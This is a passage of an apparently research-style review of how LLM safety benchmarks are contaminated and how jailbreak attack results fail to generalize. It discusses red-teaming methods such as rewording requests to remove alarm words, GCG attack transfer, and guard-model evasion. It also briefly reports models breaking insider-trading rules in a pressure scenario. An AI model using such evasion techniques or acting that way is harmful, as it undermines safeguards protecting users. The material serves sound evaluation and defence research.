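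AdvBench has a milder version of the problem. Beyer and colleagues point to its questions about drugs, which cover things that are illegal only in some places and that some developers might want their models to answer. They prefer StrongREJECT's approach of collecting rules from several developers before writing any requests. Doubtful items raise the ASR and contamination usually lowers it, so in a list with both problems the errors could offset each other and produce a believable number.

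### Shared ancestry

The lists borrow items from one another, so a defense's success on several of them is weaker evidence of a general result than researchers often take it to be. Golchin and Wetter had to remove 25 AdvBench requests from StrongREJECT before using both. Some training sets also draw on these lists. UltraSafety, a public dataset for safety training, contains requests that were created using AdvBench requests as seeds.

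To see how much the copied items matter, suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every AdvBench request, but under some attack it still complies with 40% of all other requests. The attack's ASR would be 0% on AdvBench and 37% on StrongREJECT. It would be 33% on JailbreakBench, which shares 18 of its 100 items with AdvBench, because the attack still works on 40% of the other 82. Anyone who tested on all three lists would notice the difference.

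Similar results across the lists are therefore decent evidence that a model hasn't merely memorized 520 sentences, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse other kinds of requests. The lists also resemble one another in style. A model trained on UltraSafety sees many requests derived from AdvBench, and may improve on all the lists without improving on anything unlike them. A list written by people who started from different material would be a better check, even if it were shorter.

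### How test items reach training data

The most obvious way for the lists to enter training data is through web text. They are in public code repositories and papers quote from them, so developers can collect them by accident. This exposure probably does little to make a model refuse, because the text rarely pairs a listed request with a refusal.

Safety fine-tuning has a more direct effect, because developers train the model on harmful requests paired with the answers they want. A public behavior list is a convenient source of such requests. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model trained on one dataset's prompts will look more robust on that dataset and on similar ones. They also found that several safety-trained models give unusually low probability to the "Sure, here" openings that HarmBench uses as targets, which suggests that the models saw similar openings in training.

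Developers of guard models need many requests labeled safe or unsafe, and a good test set provides them. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, says that the classifier's developers had put test data from PL-Guard, a Polish benchmark, into their training pool. The benchmark's careful, balanced labeling had made it attractive as a training source, and the developers noticed that they had included the test data only when they audited the pool source by source.

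Model-written derivatives of benchmark requests are the hardest to trace. Someone gives a model a few of the requests and asks for hundreds of variations, translations or disguised versions. These go into a dataset with a new name, and the next developer to use it may not know that it contains material derived from a benchmark.

### What audits of open training data have found

Developers who have the training data can search it for test items. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, 2026) audited the training data for their own Russian and English guard model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (*Similar Models Learn Differently*, 2026) checked a collection of safety texts they used in the last stage of pretraining small research models.

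| Audit | Test set | Test items found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| *Baszta* | PL-Guard | 899 of 900 |
| *Baszta* | PL-Guard, adversarial version | 765 of 900 |
| Oblakov and colleagues | Prompt injection, Russian | 27.1% |
| Oblakov and colleagues | Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% |
| Oblakov and colleagues | S-Eval attacks | 10.0% |
| Oblakov and colleagues | ToxicChat | 3.2% |
| Lu and colleagues | BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000 |
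| Lu and colleagues | XSTest, harmful requests | 3 of 200 |
| Lu and colleagues | AdvBench | 2 of 520 |

The overlap counts range from almost nothing to almost everything, and the high ones often arise because the training data drew on the benchmark or its source. BeaverTails was one of the sources of Lu and colleagues' safety texts, and Oblakov and colleagues had trained on the repository behind the Russian prompt-injection test. Of the four main behavior lists, only AdvBench is in the table, and its overlap is tiny. That result is reassuring about one research corpus but is little evidence about commercial models. The count also leaves out the instruction data that Lu and colleagues used afterward, from which their models learned to refuse.

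Removing overlap from the test is easier than removing it from the training data. The Polish developers dropped both PL-Guard tests, and Lu and colleagues reported BeaverTails results only for the requests that didn't overlap. Oblakov and colleagues tried to clean their training data. Their first rule, based on four-character sequences, removed 92% to 96% of the candidate rows. A stricter rule for near matches removed too many harmless Russian examples, which they had deliberately paired with harmful ones on the same topic. The stage that supplied most of the final data therefore dropped only exact copies of messages of at least 40 characters. Aegis-2.0 was on the list of tests to protect, but 21.3% of its prompts still overlapped with the training data.

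Oblakov and colleagues then rescored their guard model without the overlapping items, and its scores changed little. On Aegis-2.0, removing 199 exact matches moved F1, a score that combines missed harmful requests and false alarms, from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The largest change was on S-Eval, where the share of attacks that the guard caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. These small changes suggest that copied items weren't responsible for most of the score, but they don't rule out a wider effect of the training data, because the remaining test items may still closely resemble training items. On the Russian prompt-injection test, the guard missed only four of 4,417 attacks, so removing items could hardly change the result. The researchers therefore advise against treating that score as an independent estimate.

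### What the detection methods miss

The simplest method looks for shared text, either whole items or sequences of several words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared a guard model's training data with two safety tests for AI agents and found no shared sequences of ten words. That is good evidence against long verbatim copies. The same check would be less informative for a list like AdvBench, where a whole request may be about ten words long, because changing one word in the middle would prevent a match. *HARC* (2026), which presents a method for safety training, reports that one of its training sets overlaps with its attack benchmarks "in topic but not in exact prompt", so that set may still contain reworded benchmark prompts.

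The audit by Oblakov and colleagues illustrates what text matching misses. Their Russian and English prompt-injection tests are translations of the same 4,417 items, but the scan found 27.1% of the Russian test in the training data and 0.07% of the English one. Oblakov and colleagues note that the guard may have learned the English items through their Russian versions, and that the scan would also miss text disguised by symbols or altered spelling.

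Embeddings can catch rewordings. *StepGuard* (2026), another guard-model project, found the most similar training example for each test item and compared these similarities with the usual similarity between training examples. The comparison helps because texts on one subject always look somewhat alike. *StepGuard* notes, however, that similarity alone can't show whether the overlap improved the score.

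None of these checks work when a developer keeps the training data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of leakage in the model's behavior. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found data leakage in 57% of the papers it considered and named undisclosed training data as the main obstacle to checking.

One test for memorization gives the model the beginning of a benchmark item and checks whether it can supply the rest. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, tried this with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. They split each item at a random point and counted it as memorized if the similarity between the model's continuation and the real one was above 0.6. The average similarity was 0.34, and 3.5% of the items exceeded the threshold, so they concluded that memorization was unlikely.

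Another test uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which Zhang and colleagues used to look for memorized arithmetic problems. A common version, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely words, such as the lowest 10%. New text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, whereas text from the model's training data tends to contain fewer. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) applied Min-K% Prob to Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and found that several fine-tuning datasets were unlikely to have been in its training data.

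| Method | What it requires | What it can miss | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Training data | Translations, rewordings, disguised text | Shared templates |
| Embedding similarity | Training data | Text that the embedding model handles badly | Texts on the same subject |
| Completing an item | Access to the model | Items the model can't or won't recite | Predictable endings |
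| Likelihood | Word probabilities | Requests that the model saw only as input | Formulaic sentences |

Completion and likelihood tests have a particular weakness with harmful requests, because safety fine-tuning often trains the model only on the answer and not on the request before it. Oblakov and colleagues trained their guard this way, so that only the verdict and the marker that ends the answer counted. A model can learn to refuse or flag a listed request this way without becoming any better at reciting it, so a completion test would find nothing even if the whole list had been in the training data. With AdvBench, a test is also likely to give false signs of exposure, because the sentences are so alike that a model could guess some endings without having seen them.

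Testing with a model released before the benchmark avoids these problems, because the model can't have trained on it. Shi and colleagues also tested their defense with GPT-3.5, which came out before AgentDojo. The defense still cut the attack success rate from 55% to 7%, though with GPT-4.1 the rate fell to zero. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so hardly any model in current use is old enough to serve as such a control.

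## Experiments with new and reworded prompts

Reading a benchmark's requests can show that they are repetitive and blunt, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a model that refuses them also refuses others. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, and one found that harmful answers went from rare to almost universal when the prompts were changed. The results are hard to explain because a request that is new to a model is often also harder to recognize as harmful.

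### Matching new requests to old ones

If the developer who banned soup recipes suspects that the model has memorized the ten requests on the list, a fair test would be to ask just as plainly for ten other soups. If the model refuses the old requests but complies with the new ones, memorization is a likely explanation. An indirect request, such as asking what to do with leeks and a lot of hot water, would be a worse test because the model might comply without recognizing that the answer is a soup.

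In general,

ASR on new requests − ASR on listed requests = effect of unfamiliarity + effect of difficulty + sampling error.

To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by matching the new requests to the old in topic, difficulty and style, as Zhang and colleagues did for school arithmetic. They can also estimate the effect of difficulty with a model that cannot have seen the old requests. If that model's ASR also rises, the new requests are harder, and researchers can subtract its rise from the other models' rises. The experiments on harmful requests all fall short of this design, most often in how they control for difficulty.

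### Rewordings that stay blunt

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and prepared four other versions of each: an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. All five models received the same texts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

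| Model | Listed wording | English paraphrase | Any of the five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 25.1% |

Rates fell with paraphrasing for four of the five models, and the average fell from 12.4% to 11.1%. If these models had merely memorized refusals to the listed sentences, the rates should have risen. Of the 20 comparisons between the listed wording and another version, six were statistically significant, and five of those were decreases. The sixth was GPT-4o mini's increase to 13.5% in Chinese.

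Zhou and colleagues draw attention to the last column instead. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the listed wording but a harmful one in at least one other wording. To check whether this was only the effect of asking several times, they sent the listed wording five times to two of the models. The safety verdict didn't change for any of the 370 requests, so the wording matters. They conclude that testing only one wording makes a model look safer than it is.

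Any single wording, including the listed one, misses some of the requests that fail under other wordings. On average, a wording picked at random exposes 53% of the requests that fail in at least one of the five. The listed wording exposes about 58%, based on the published rates, so it does not make the models look safer than the alternatives do.

Rewording can also change results in either direction. It led models to refuse 6% to 18% of the harmless XSTest requests they had previously answered. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes the same instability on general questions, where models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase. A researcher who looks only at the items that got worse could easily mistake this instability for contamination.

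The study has some weak points. Its tests would probably have missed a shift of less than about four percentage points, given the typical number of disagreements between two wordings. Claude judged both the answers and whether each rewording kept the original prompt's intent. It found that 92% of the paraphrases did, but only 82% of the indirect questions. One person checked 185 of Claude's verdicts on the answers and agreed closely with them. All five target models date from 2024 or 2025.

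A more basic limit is that a paraphrase is still the same request. A model that learned in training to refuse a benchmark request may well refuse its paraphrases too, yet comply with a new request on the same topic. The result is therefore evidence against memorization of exact sentences, but it does not rule out other kinds of contamination.

### Rewordings without the alarm words

Golchin and Wetter used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to reword each request, removing alarming words but keeping the harmful intent, and gave both the original and reworded versions to ten models.

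| List | Requests | Mean ASR, original | Mean ASR, alarm words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

After rewriting, attack success rates ranged from 70.5% to 96.5% across the models. Golchin and Wetter had developed their rewriting method on AdvBench and HarmBench, and it worked equally well on StrongREJECT, so the method does not seem overfitted to the lists it came from. They also had GPT-5.1 rewrite the failed prompts again, several times, which raised success rates to between 90% and 100%. Because this attack got several tries at each failed prompt, its success rates can't be compared with those from one try at the original wording.

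Three of the models also appear in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Paraphrases that stayed blunt raised GPT-4o's rate from 5.4% to 7.0%, while removing the alarm words raised it from 0% to 81% on AdvBench and from 0.5% to 89% on HarmBench. GPT-4o's refusals seem to have depended heavily on blunt wording and hardly at all on the exact sentences in the lists. That would be a failure of coverage, which safety training on many similarly blunt requests could have caused even without contamination by the listed items.

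How much of the rise is real depends on how reliably GPT-5.1 rewrote the requests and judged the answers. If a rewritten request lost some of its harmful intent, GPT-5.1 might fail to detect the loss when judging the answer, because it had written the request itself. The success criteria also differed. An answer to an original request counted as a success if GPT-5.1 rated it unsafe, while an answer to a rewritten request had to be both unsafe and usable in practice. The second criterion is stricter, but GPT-5.1 also received a description of the original harmful intent when applying it, which may have led it to rate mild answers as more harmful.

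The choice of judge may affect the results, since reported rates for the original wording differ. Golchin and Wetter report that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to none of the AdvBench requests and 0.5% of those from HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues found a rate of 15.1% for the same model on requests from the same two lists. The two groups used different selections of requests, settings and judges, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. If the higher figure is right, the rise for that model is still about 70 percentage points.

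Golchin and Wetter had three human experts rate 100 of the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts' majority verdict on safety 90% of the time (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%) and on practicality 94% of the time (89% to 98%). Pairs of experts agreed with each other less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality. This comparison slightly favors GPT-5.1, because the majority verdict of three people is more consistent than one person's. As Golchin and Wetter acknowledge, most of the sampled answers also fell into one class, so a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have scored well too. Still, an error rate of 10% can't produce a rise of 84 points. A larger worry is that nobody independent appears to have compared each rewritten request with its original.

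Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that free public datasets are inadequate. A replication by someone else would therefore be useful, preferably with separate models for rewriting and judging.

Even if every number is right, the experiment provides little evidence about whether models are familiar with the benchmark lists. Removing the words that signal harm makes a request harder to recognize as harmful, so a model that had never seen any of the lists might react the same way.

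### Guard models on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that contamination may partly explain these drops and advises choosing guard models by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts.

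The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only ten of the 145 new ones. A guard model that rarely flags anything gets all the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set even if the new prompts are no harder for it. It is fairer to compare the share of harmful prompts that each model caught. Young doesn't report this separately for the two sets, but the published totals limit it to a narrow range, because the only unknown is how many of the ten new harmless prompts the model got right.

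| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

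LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent loss of 26 points is almost entirely due to the different mix of prompts in the two sets. The model caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each. The losses of the three best models are real and large.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B loses little on new prompts, but that is a poor reason to choose it, since it caught about half of the harmful prompts in either set and got a third of the harmless ones wrong. Young reports that it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, so in most of the remaining failures its output must have contained no verdict that the scoring program could read. On about 11% of prompts, it answered the request instead of classifying it.

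Apart from contamination, an obvious explanation for the better models' drop is that Young wrote the new prompts to be subtler than the public ones. Average error rates on the public prompts, which are not new, range from about 9% on the easiest category of JailbreakBench requests to 57% on one collection of jailbreak prompts. The rates for the five main groups of new prompts range from 77% to 97%, and these prompts may simply be harder. The label of one new prompt is also debatable. Young gives it as an example of a prompt that is hard to detect, but it is a general question about how organizations protect themselves against social engineering, which many people would answer without hesitation.

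Young concedes most of this, including that contamination is unproven and that an author who writes attack prompts may favor the kinds they expect to work. The experiment shows that a guard model can be excellent on public prompts and poor on subtle ones. To link this difference to the model's familiarity with the public prompts, one would need to compare old and new prompts that are equally subtle, by adding either 135 blunt new ones or 135 subtle old ones.

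Another experiment held style constant and varied familiarity with the topic. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed whole risk topics from a small guard model's training data and then tested the model on those topics. In three of four cases, it did about as well as a version trained on everything, but on copyright violations its accuracy fell to 62.2%. Prompts from the same dataset share a style, so the result may not hold for prompts from elsewhere, but it shows that a classifier can learn more than a list of forbidden subjects. Fomin (2026) left out whole datasets rather than topics and found that ordinary test splits could overstate by up to 8.4 points how well a prompt classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. That inflation is noticeable but far smaller than the gaps in Young's table.

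Guard models are also sensitive to wording when they check answers. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on paraphrased answers. Across the models, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the answers that the guard had confidently rated unsafe, and for fewer than 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. In one example, a guard gave a plain refusal a safety score of 0.98 and another refusal, which contained the word "unsafe", a score of 0.41.

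Selection probably explains some of the lopsided result. Few answers seem to have been in the unsafe group (one of the percentages, 35.71%, is what 5 out of 14 gives), and when low scores are rare, many of them are flukes that a second measurement won't repeat. Engstrom and colleagues found the same effect in the replication of ImageNet. In addition, one small language model produced the answers, paraphrased them and decided which paraphrases had kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos reduced the flips considerably by training the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose by about 2.5% on average. In styles that the training hadn't covered, the two guards with published figures reversed unsafe verdicts less often than before, but safe verdicts more often.

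### A detector that went from perfect to zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in a comparison of its own small attack detector with others. A detector from the security company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on the paper's in-house test of 50 prompts, but 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Neves and colleagues present this as evidence that the detector had memorized public data and could not generalize.

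A simpler explanation is that the detector is meant to catch prompt injection, which means instructions planted in a text to take over the application that reads it. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The JailbreakBench requests in this comparison are plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks or planted instructions, so the detector should let them through. It flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, as one would expect.

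The score of zero is also arithmetically odd. Neves and colleagues say they report each detector's best F1 over all thresholds. At a low enough threshold, a detector flags everything, so on this test it misses nothing and half of its alarms are correct. That gives an F1 of 0.667, so no detector's best score can be lower. Two other scores in the same table are also below 0.667.

GuardNet scored 0.92 on the in-house test, after its developers had tuned the threshold there, and 0.714 on JailbreakBench. Some of the difference is the kind of selection effect to expect with a 50-item test. But 0.714 is barely above the score for flagging everything, and GuardNet wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

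Neves and colleagues call JailbreakBench a blind test whose examples none of the detectors had seen. That is doubtful, because nearly half of its harmful requests come from older lists, and a detector trained on those lists may have seen them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) left those requests out of a validation set to avoid this kind of overlap.

### When a published prompt draws more violations

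Familiarity with a prompt should make a model look safer if it saw the prompt together with a refusal, but could have the opposite effect if it saw the prompt in some other context. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, argue that this has happened with a well-known test scenario that pressures a model to trade on inside information and has been public since November 2023. They wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, a quarter of them much shorter than the original, a quarter much longer and the rest of similar length. They ran the original and each variant 100 times on every model.

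Alibaba's Qwen 3 broke the law in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with the much shorter variants. Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and about 1% with the much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, whatever the wording. Henselmans and Libert suggest that exposure to the published prompt in training made Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 more likely to break the law when given that prompt.

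The details only partly fit this explanation. Qwen 3 did about as badly on variants of similar length as on the published text, so the exact wording can't be what mattered for that model. Much shorter variants probably also convey less of the pressure that tempts a model to break the law, which would make them easier to refuse. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a fuller account of the same experiment, acknowledges that some models whose training data predates the prompt's publication also did worst on or near the published version. Familiarity with the prompt can't explain those models' results.

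Aithos proposes that the published prompt has an unusually effective combination of length, structure and framing. That seems likely. The original researchers reported the scenario because GPT-4 often broke the law in it, and a wording that stands out for producing violations will tend to produce more of them than its rewordings, for the same reason that the best of 20 attack variants does worse on a new list. An earlier Aithos study, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), reports that superficial changes to an insider-trading scenario raised three models' violation rates from 0% to between 70% and 88%.

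So the experiment doesn't establish that publication made these models less safe. It does show that testing with a published prompt can overstate a model's failures as well as hide them, so researchers shouldn't assume that familiarity always makes a model look better.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

Young's new prompts differed from the old ones in both familiarity and subtlety. To separate the two, researchers would need four sets of requests: listed and new ones, each in a blunt version and a version without the alarm words. If the rate were higher for new blunt requests than for listed blunt ones, that would point to familiarity. If it rose only when the alarm words were removed, and rose equally for listed and new requests, the problem would be coverage.

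The new requests would have to come from people following the procedure used to create the old list, with the same topics in the same proportions. Raters who don't know which requests are new should be unable to pick them out, and separate raters should confirm that each rewritten request still asks for the same thing. The judge should be a different model from the rewriter and apply the same rule to all four sets.

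Matching by hand is never perfect, but researchers can avoid it with an open model. They would write a large pool of new requests, split it at random, and add only one half, paired with refusals, to the model's safety training. The random split makes the two halves equally difficult apart from sampling error, so any further difference in ASR is the effect of familiarity. This would show how much contamination can inflate a score, but measuring how much it has inflated the scores of commercial models still requires the matched sets.

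The number of requests depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each set needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent requests, where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates on the two sets.

| ASR on listed requests | ASR on new requests | Requests needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 47 |
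| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,210 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,531 |

With JailbreakBench's 100 requests and 100 new ones, a rate of 5% would have to rise to about 17% for researchers to detect the change reliably. Subtracting the change in a control model roughly doubles the number of requests needed. Ten requests would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Golchin and Wetter report. An independent reading of the rewritten requests would therefore help settle the doubts about that effect, but a larger sample would not.

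A sensible target for a test of familiarity is to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% on the fixed list to 10% on new requests, because a rise that large would mean that the list had missed half of a model's failures. With a control model, detecting it takes somewhat under 900 new requests, fewer than the number of arithmetic problems in GSM1k. The test would also need little computation, because the models would receive each request once, in plain form, with no automated attacks.

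## Whether attack results hold beyond what the attacks were tuned on

Researchers have to develop an attack on some set of requests, a target model and a judge. If they report its score on the same requests, model and judge, that score may overstate how well the attack works elsewhere. Attack papers differ widely in how much they separate development from testing, and in how many tries they allow an attack before counting it as a failure.

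### What an attack can be fitted to

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack method as a procedure that takes a model L₀, a set of requests D₀ and a judge J₀ and produces one or more ways of changing a request. Researchers then test these changes on a target model L and a set of requests D, and score the results with a judge J. Any of these may differ from the ones used to build the attack. An attack can also be fitted to the target model's decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks words and how long its responses can be.

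| What the attack may be fitted to | How to hold it out | What a large drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Score on requests nobody used to build the attack | The attack suits only some kinds of request |
| Target model | Score on another developer's model | The attack exploits a quirk of one model |
| Judge | Score with a judge the attack never consulted | The attack produces answers that fool one judge |
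| Decoding settings | Score at settings nobody chose for the attack | The attack needs unusual settings |

How much a split between D₀ and D matters depends on the kind of attack. If an attack runs a fresh search for every request, splitting the requests tests only the choices that all the searches share, such as the number of steps. A split is necessary when an attack learns something once, such as a fixed piece of text or a trained rewriting model, and applies it to every request. For example, an attacker who develops a single phrase on requests about leek, onion and tomato soup may end up with a phrase about vegetables, which won't help with fish soup.

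Besides the single attack that held up on 100 new AdvBench requests, Zou and colleagues ran fresh searches with the same method.

| Target model | Fresh search for each of 100 requests | One attack, 25 tuning requests | Same attack, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The drops in the last column are imprecise because there were only 25 tuning requests. For Llama 2, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to 19 points. The 84% figure is more useful because its margin of error is 7 points and it doesn't require a comparison with the tuning requests.

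Surprisingly, the shared attack did better on Llama 2 than a separate search for each request. Perhaps tuning on 25 requests at once rules out solutions that suit only one of them, much as more training data usually reduces overfitting.

Mazeika and colleagues ban tuning on HarmBench's 410 test items or rewordings of them. For attacks that run a fresh search for each request, this must mean that researchers settle the method before the attack receives the test requests, since the HarmBench pipeline begins by giving the attack those requests. The ban on rewordings also affects attacks learned from AdvBench, since some HarmBench items modeled on that list may be close enough to its entries to count as rewordings.

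### Scores that include the training requests

Splitting a benchmark into training and test requests keeps overfitting from inflating a score only if the score excludes the training requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained an attack on a random 80% of AdvBench. They report most results on all 520 requests, for comparability with other attacks, and compare results on the training and held-out requests in an appendix.

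To see what this can do to a score, suppose that such an attack succeeds on 95% of its training requests and 75% of the held-out ones. Its score on the full list is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%.

That is 16 points above the rate on held-out requests. In general, the inflation equals the share of the list used for training times the gap between the rates on training and held-out requests.

A reader who has only the combined score can calculate the lowest possible held-out success rate by assuming the attack succeeded on every training request. That rate is (score − f) / (1 − f), where f is the share of the list used for training.

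| Share of the list used for training | Combined score (95% on training items, 75% on the rest) | Lowest held-out rate consistent with that score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 74.7% |
| 20% | 79% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 80% | 91% | 55% |

When an attack is tuned on a fifth of a benchmark's behaviors, its success rate on the full list is still informative about how well it works on the held-out behaviors. But when it is tuned on four fifths of them, a success rate of 91% on the full list is compatible with any held-out rate from 55% to 100%.

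Scoring every attack on all 520 requests doesn't compare them fairly when one attack has trained on 416 of those requests and the others haven't. It would be fairer to compare them on the remaining 104, which anyone who has saved the other attacks' results for each request can do without running them again. The results would be noisier, with a margin of error of about 8 points around a 75% success rate. A researcher with enough computing power could avoid this extra noise by training the attack five times, holding out a different fifth of the requests each time, and testing it on the held-out requests until all 520 are covered.

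Even the 104 held-out AdvBench items are not entirely new. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench's items have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the list. In a random split, a held-out item's near-duplicate has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so more than a third of the held-out items would have a close copy there. It would be better to group near-duplicates before splitting and keep each group on one side.

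Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, calibrated an attack on 100 HarmBench requests that also count toward its reported score, then recalibrated it on 100 AdvBench requests before testing it on AdvBench. This test shows whether the procedure works again when repeated with other requests, which matters because a real attacker could also write 100 requests. It doesn't show whether the attack calibrated on HarmBench would work on AdvBench, which would require running it there without recalibration.

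These two papers can't establish how common such practices are, but they show that knowing a split or a second list exists is not enough to interpret a score.

### Other target models

Zou and colleagues also tested whether an attack tuned on open models works on commercial ones that the attacker can't inspect. They tuned some attack prompts on Vicuna alone and others on both Vicuna and Guanaco, then sent them to five commercial models with 388 test requests.

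| Target model in 2023 | Plain request | Better of two prompts tuned on Vicuna | Any of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The attack clearly carried over to some models but hardly at all to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that it worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, GPT-3.5 wasn't a fully independent test, although nobody had tuned the attack on it directly.

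The middle column reports the better of two prompts. If the two were equally good, picking the better one over 388 requests would add only about 1.4 points. The last column counts a success if any of four prompts works, so part of its advantage comes from extra tries. Zou and colleagues also had a team member reword the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, with 30 seconds for each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. This is convincing evidence that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable, but it would be useless as an estimate of the attack's success rate, because a person had changed the test items after seeing which ones failed.

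Tuning for longer can make transfer worse. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and fell during the second half, while the fit to the open models leveled off. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack may have overfit to the open models. A researcher could stop the search when success on the commercial models peaks, but the attack would then be tuned on those models too.

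An attack's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on models from other families. HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) compared 33 models and defenses and found that success rates were similar for small and large models of the same family but varied widely between families. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model. If an attack is tuned on a 7-billion-parameter model, success on the 13-billion-parameter version is therefore only weak evidence that it will work on other models.

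### Small differences in implementation

Two researchers can run the same attack on the same model and get quite different scores. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the search method from the AdvBench paper, against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups. The setups differed in the chat template (the fixed text and markers wrapped around a user's message), the filter that discards unusable attack text, and the numerical precision of the model's parameters.

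| Chat template | Filter | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommended | From the nanoGCG software | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommended | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's recommended | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommended | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Among the setups with a system message (standing instructions to the model), the attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 71% to 85%. Switching templates accounts for 8 points of the difference and lower precision for the other 6. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since even a run on all 520 AdvBench requests has a margin of error of about 4 points.

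On Llama 2, mishandling an invisible space character lowered GCG's success rate by 28%. Such mistakes produce no error message, and researchers have less reason to look for them when a competing attack scores poorly than when their own does. Errors can also raise a score. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used software, including HarmBench's, often fails to filter out attack text that a user couldn't send through a chat window.

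A new attack that beats GCG by 10 points may therefore beat it only as GCG was run in that comparison. The comparison is more convincing if the researchers first reproduce GCG's published score in their own setup.

### Choosing a subset

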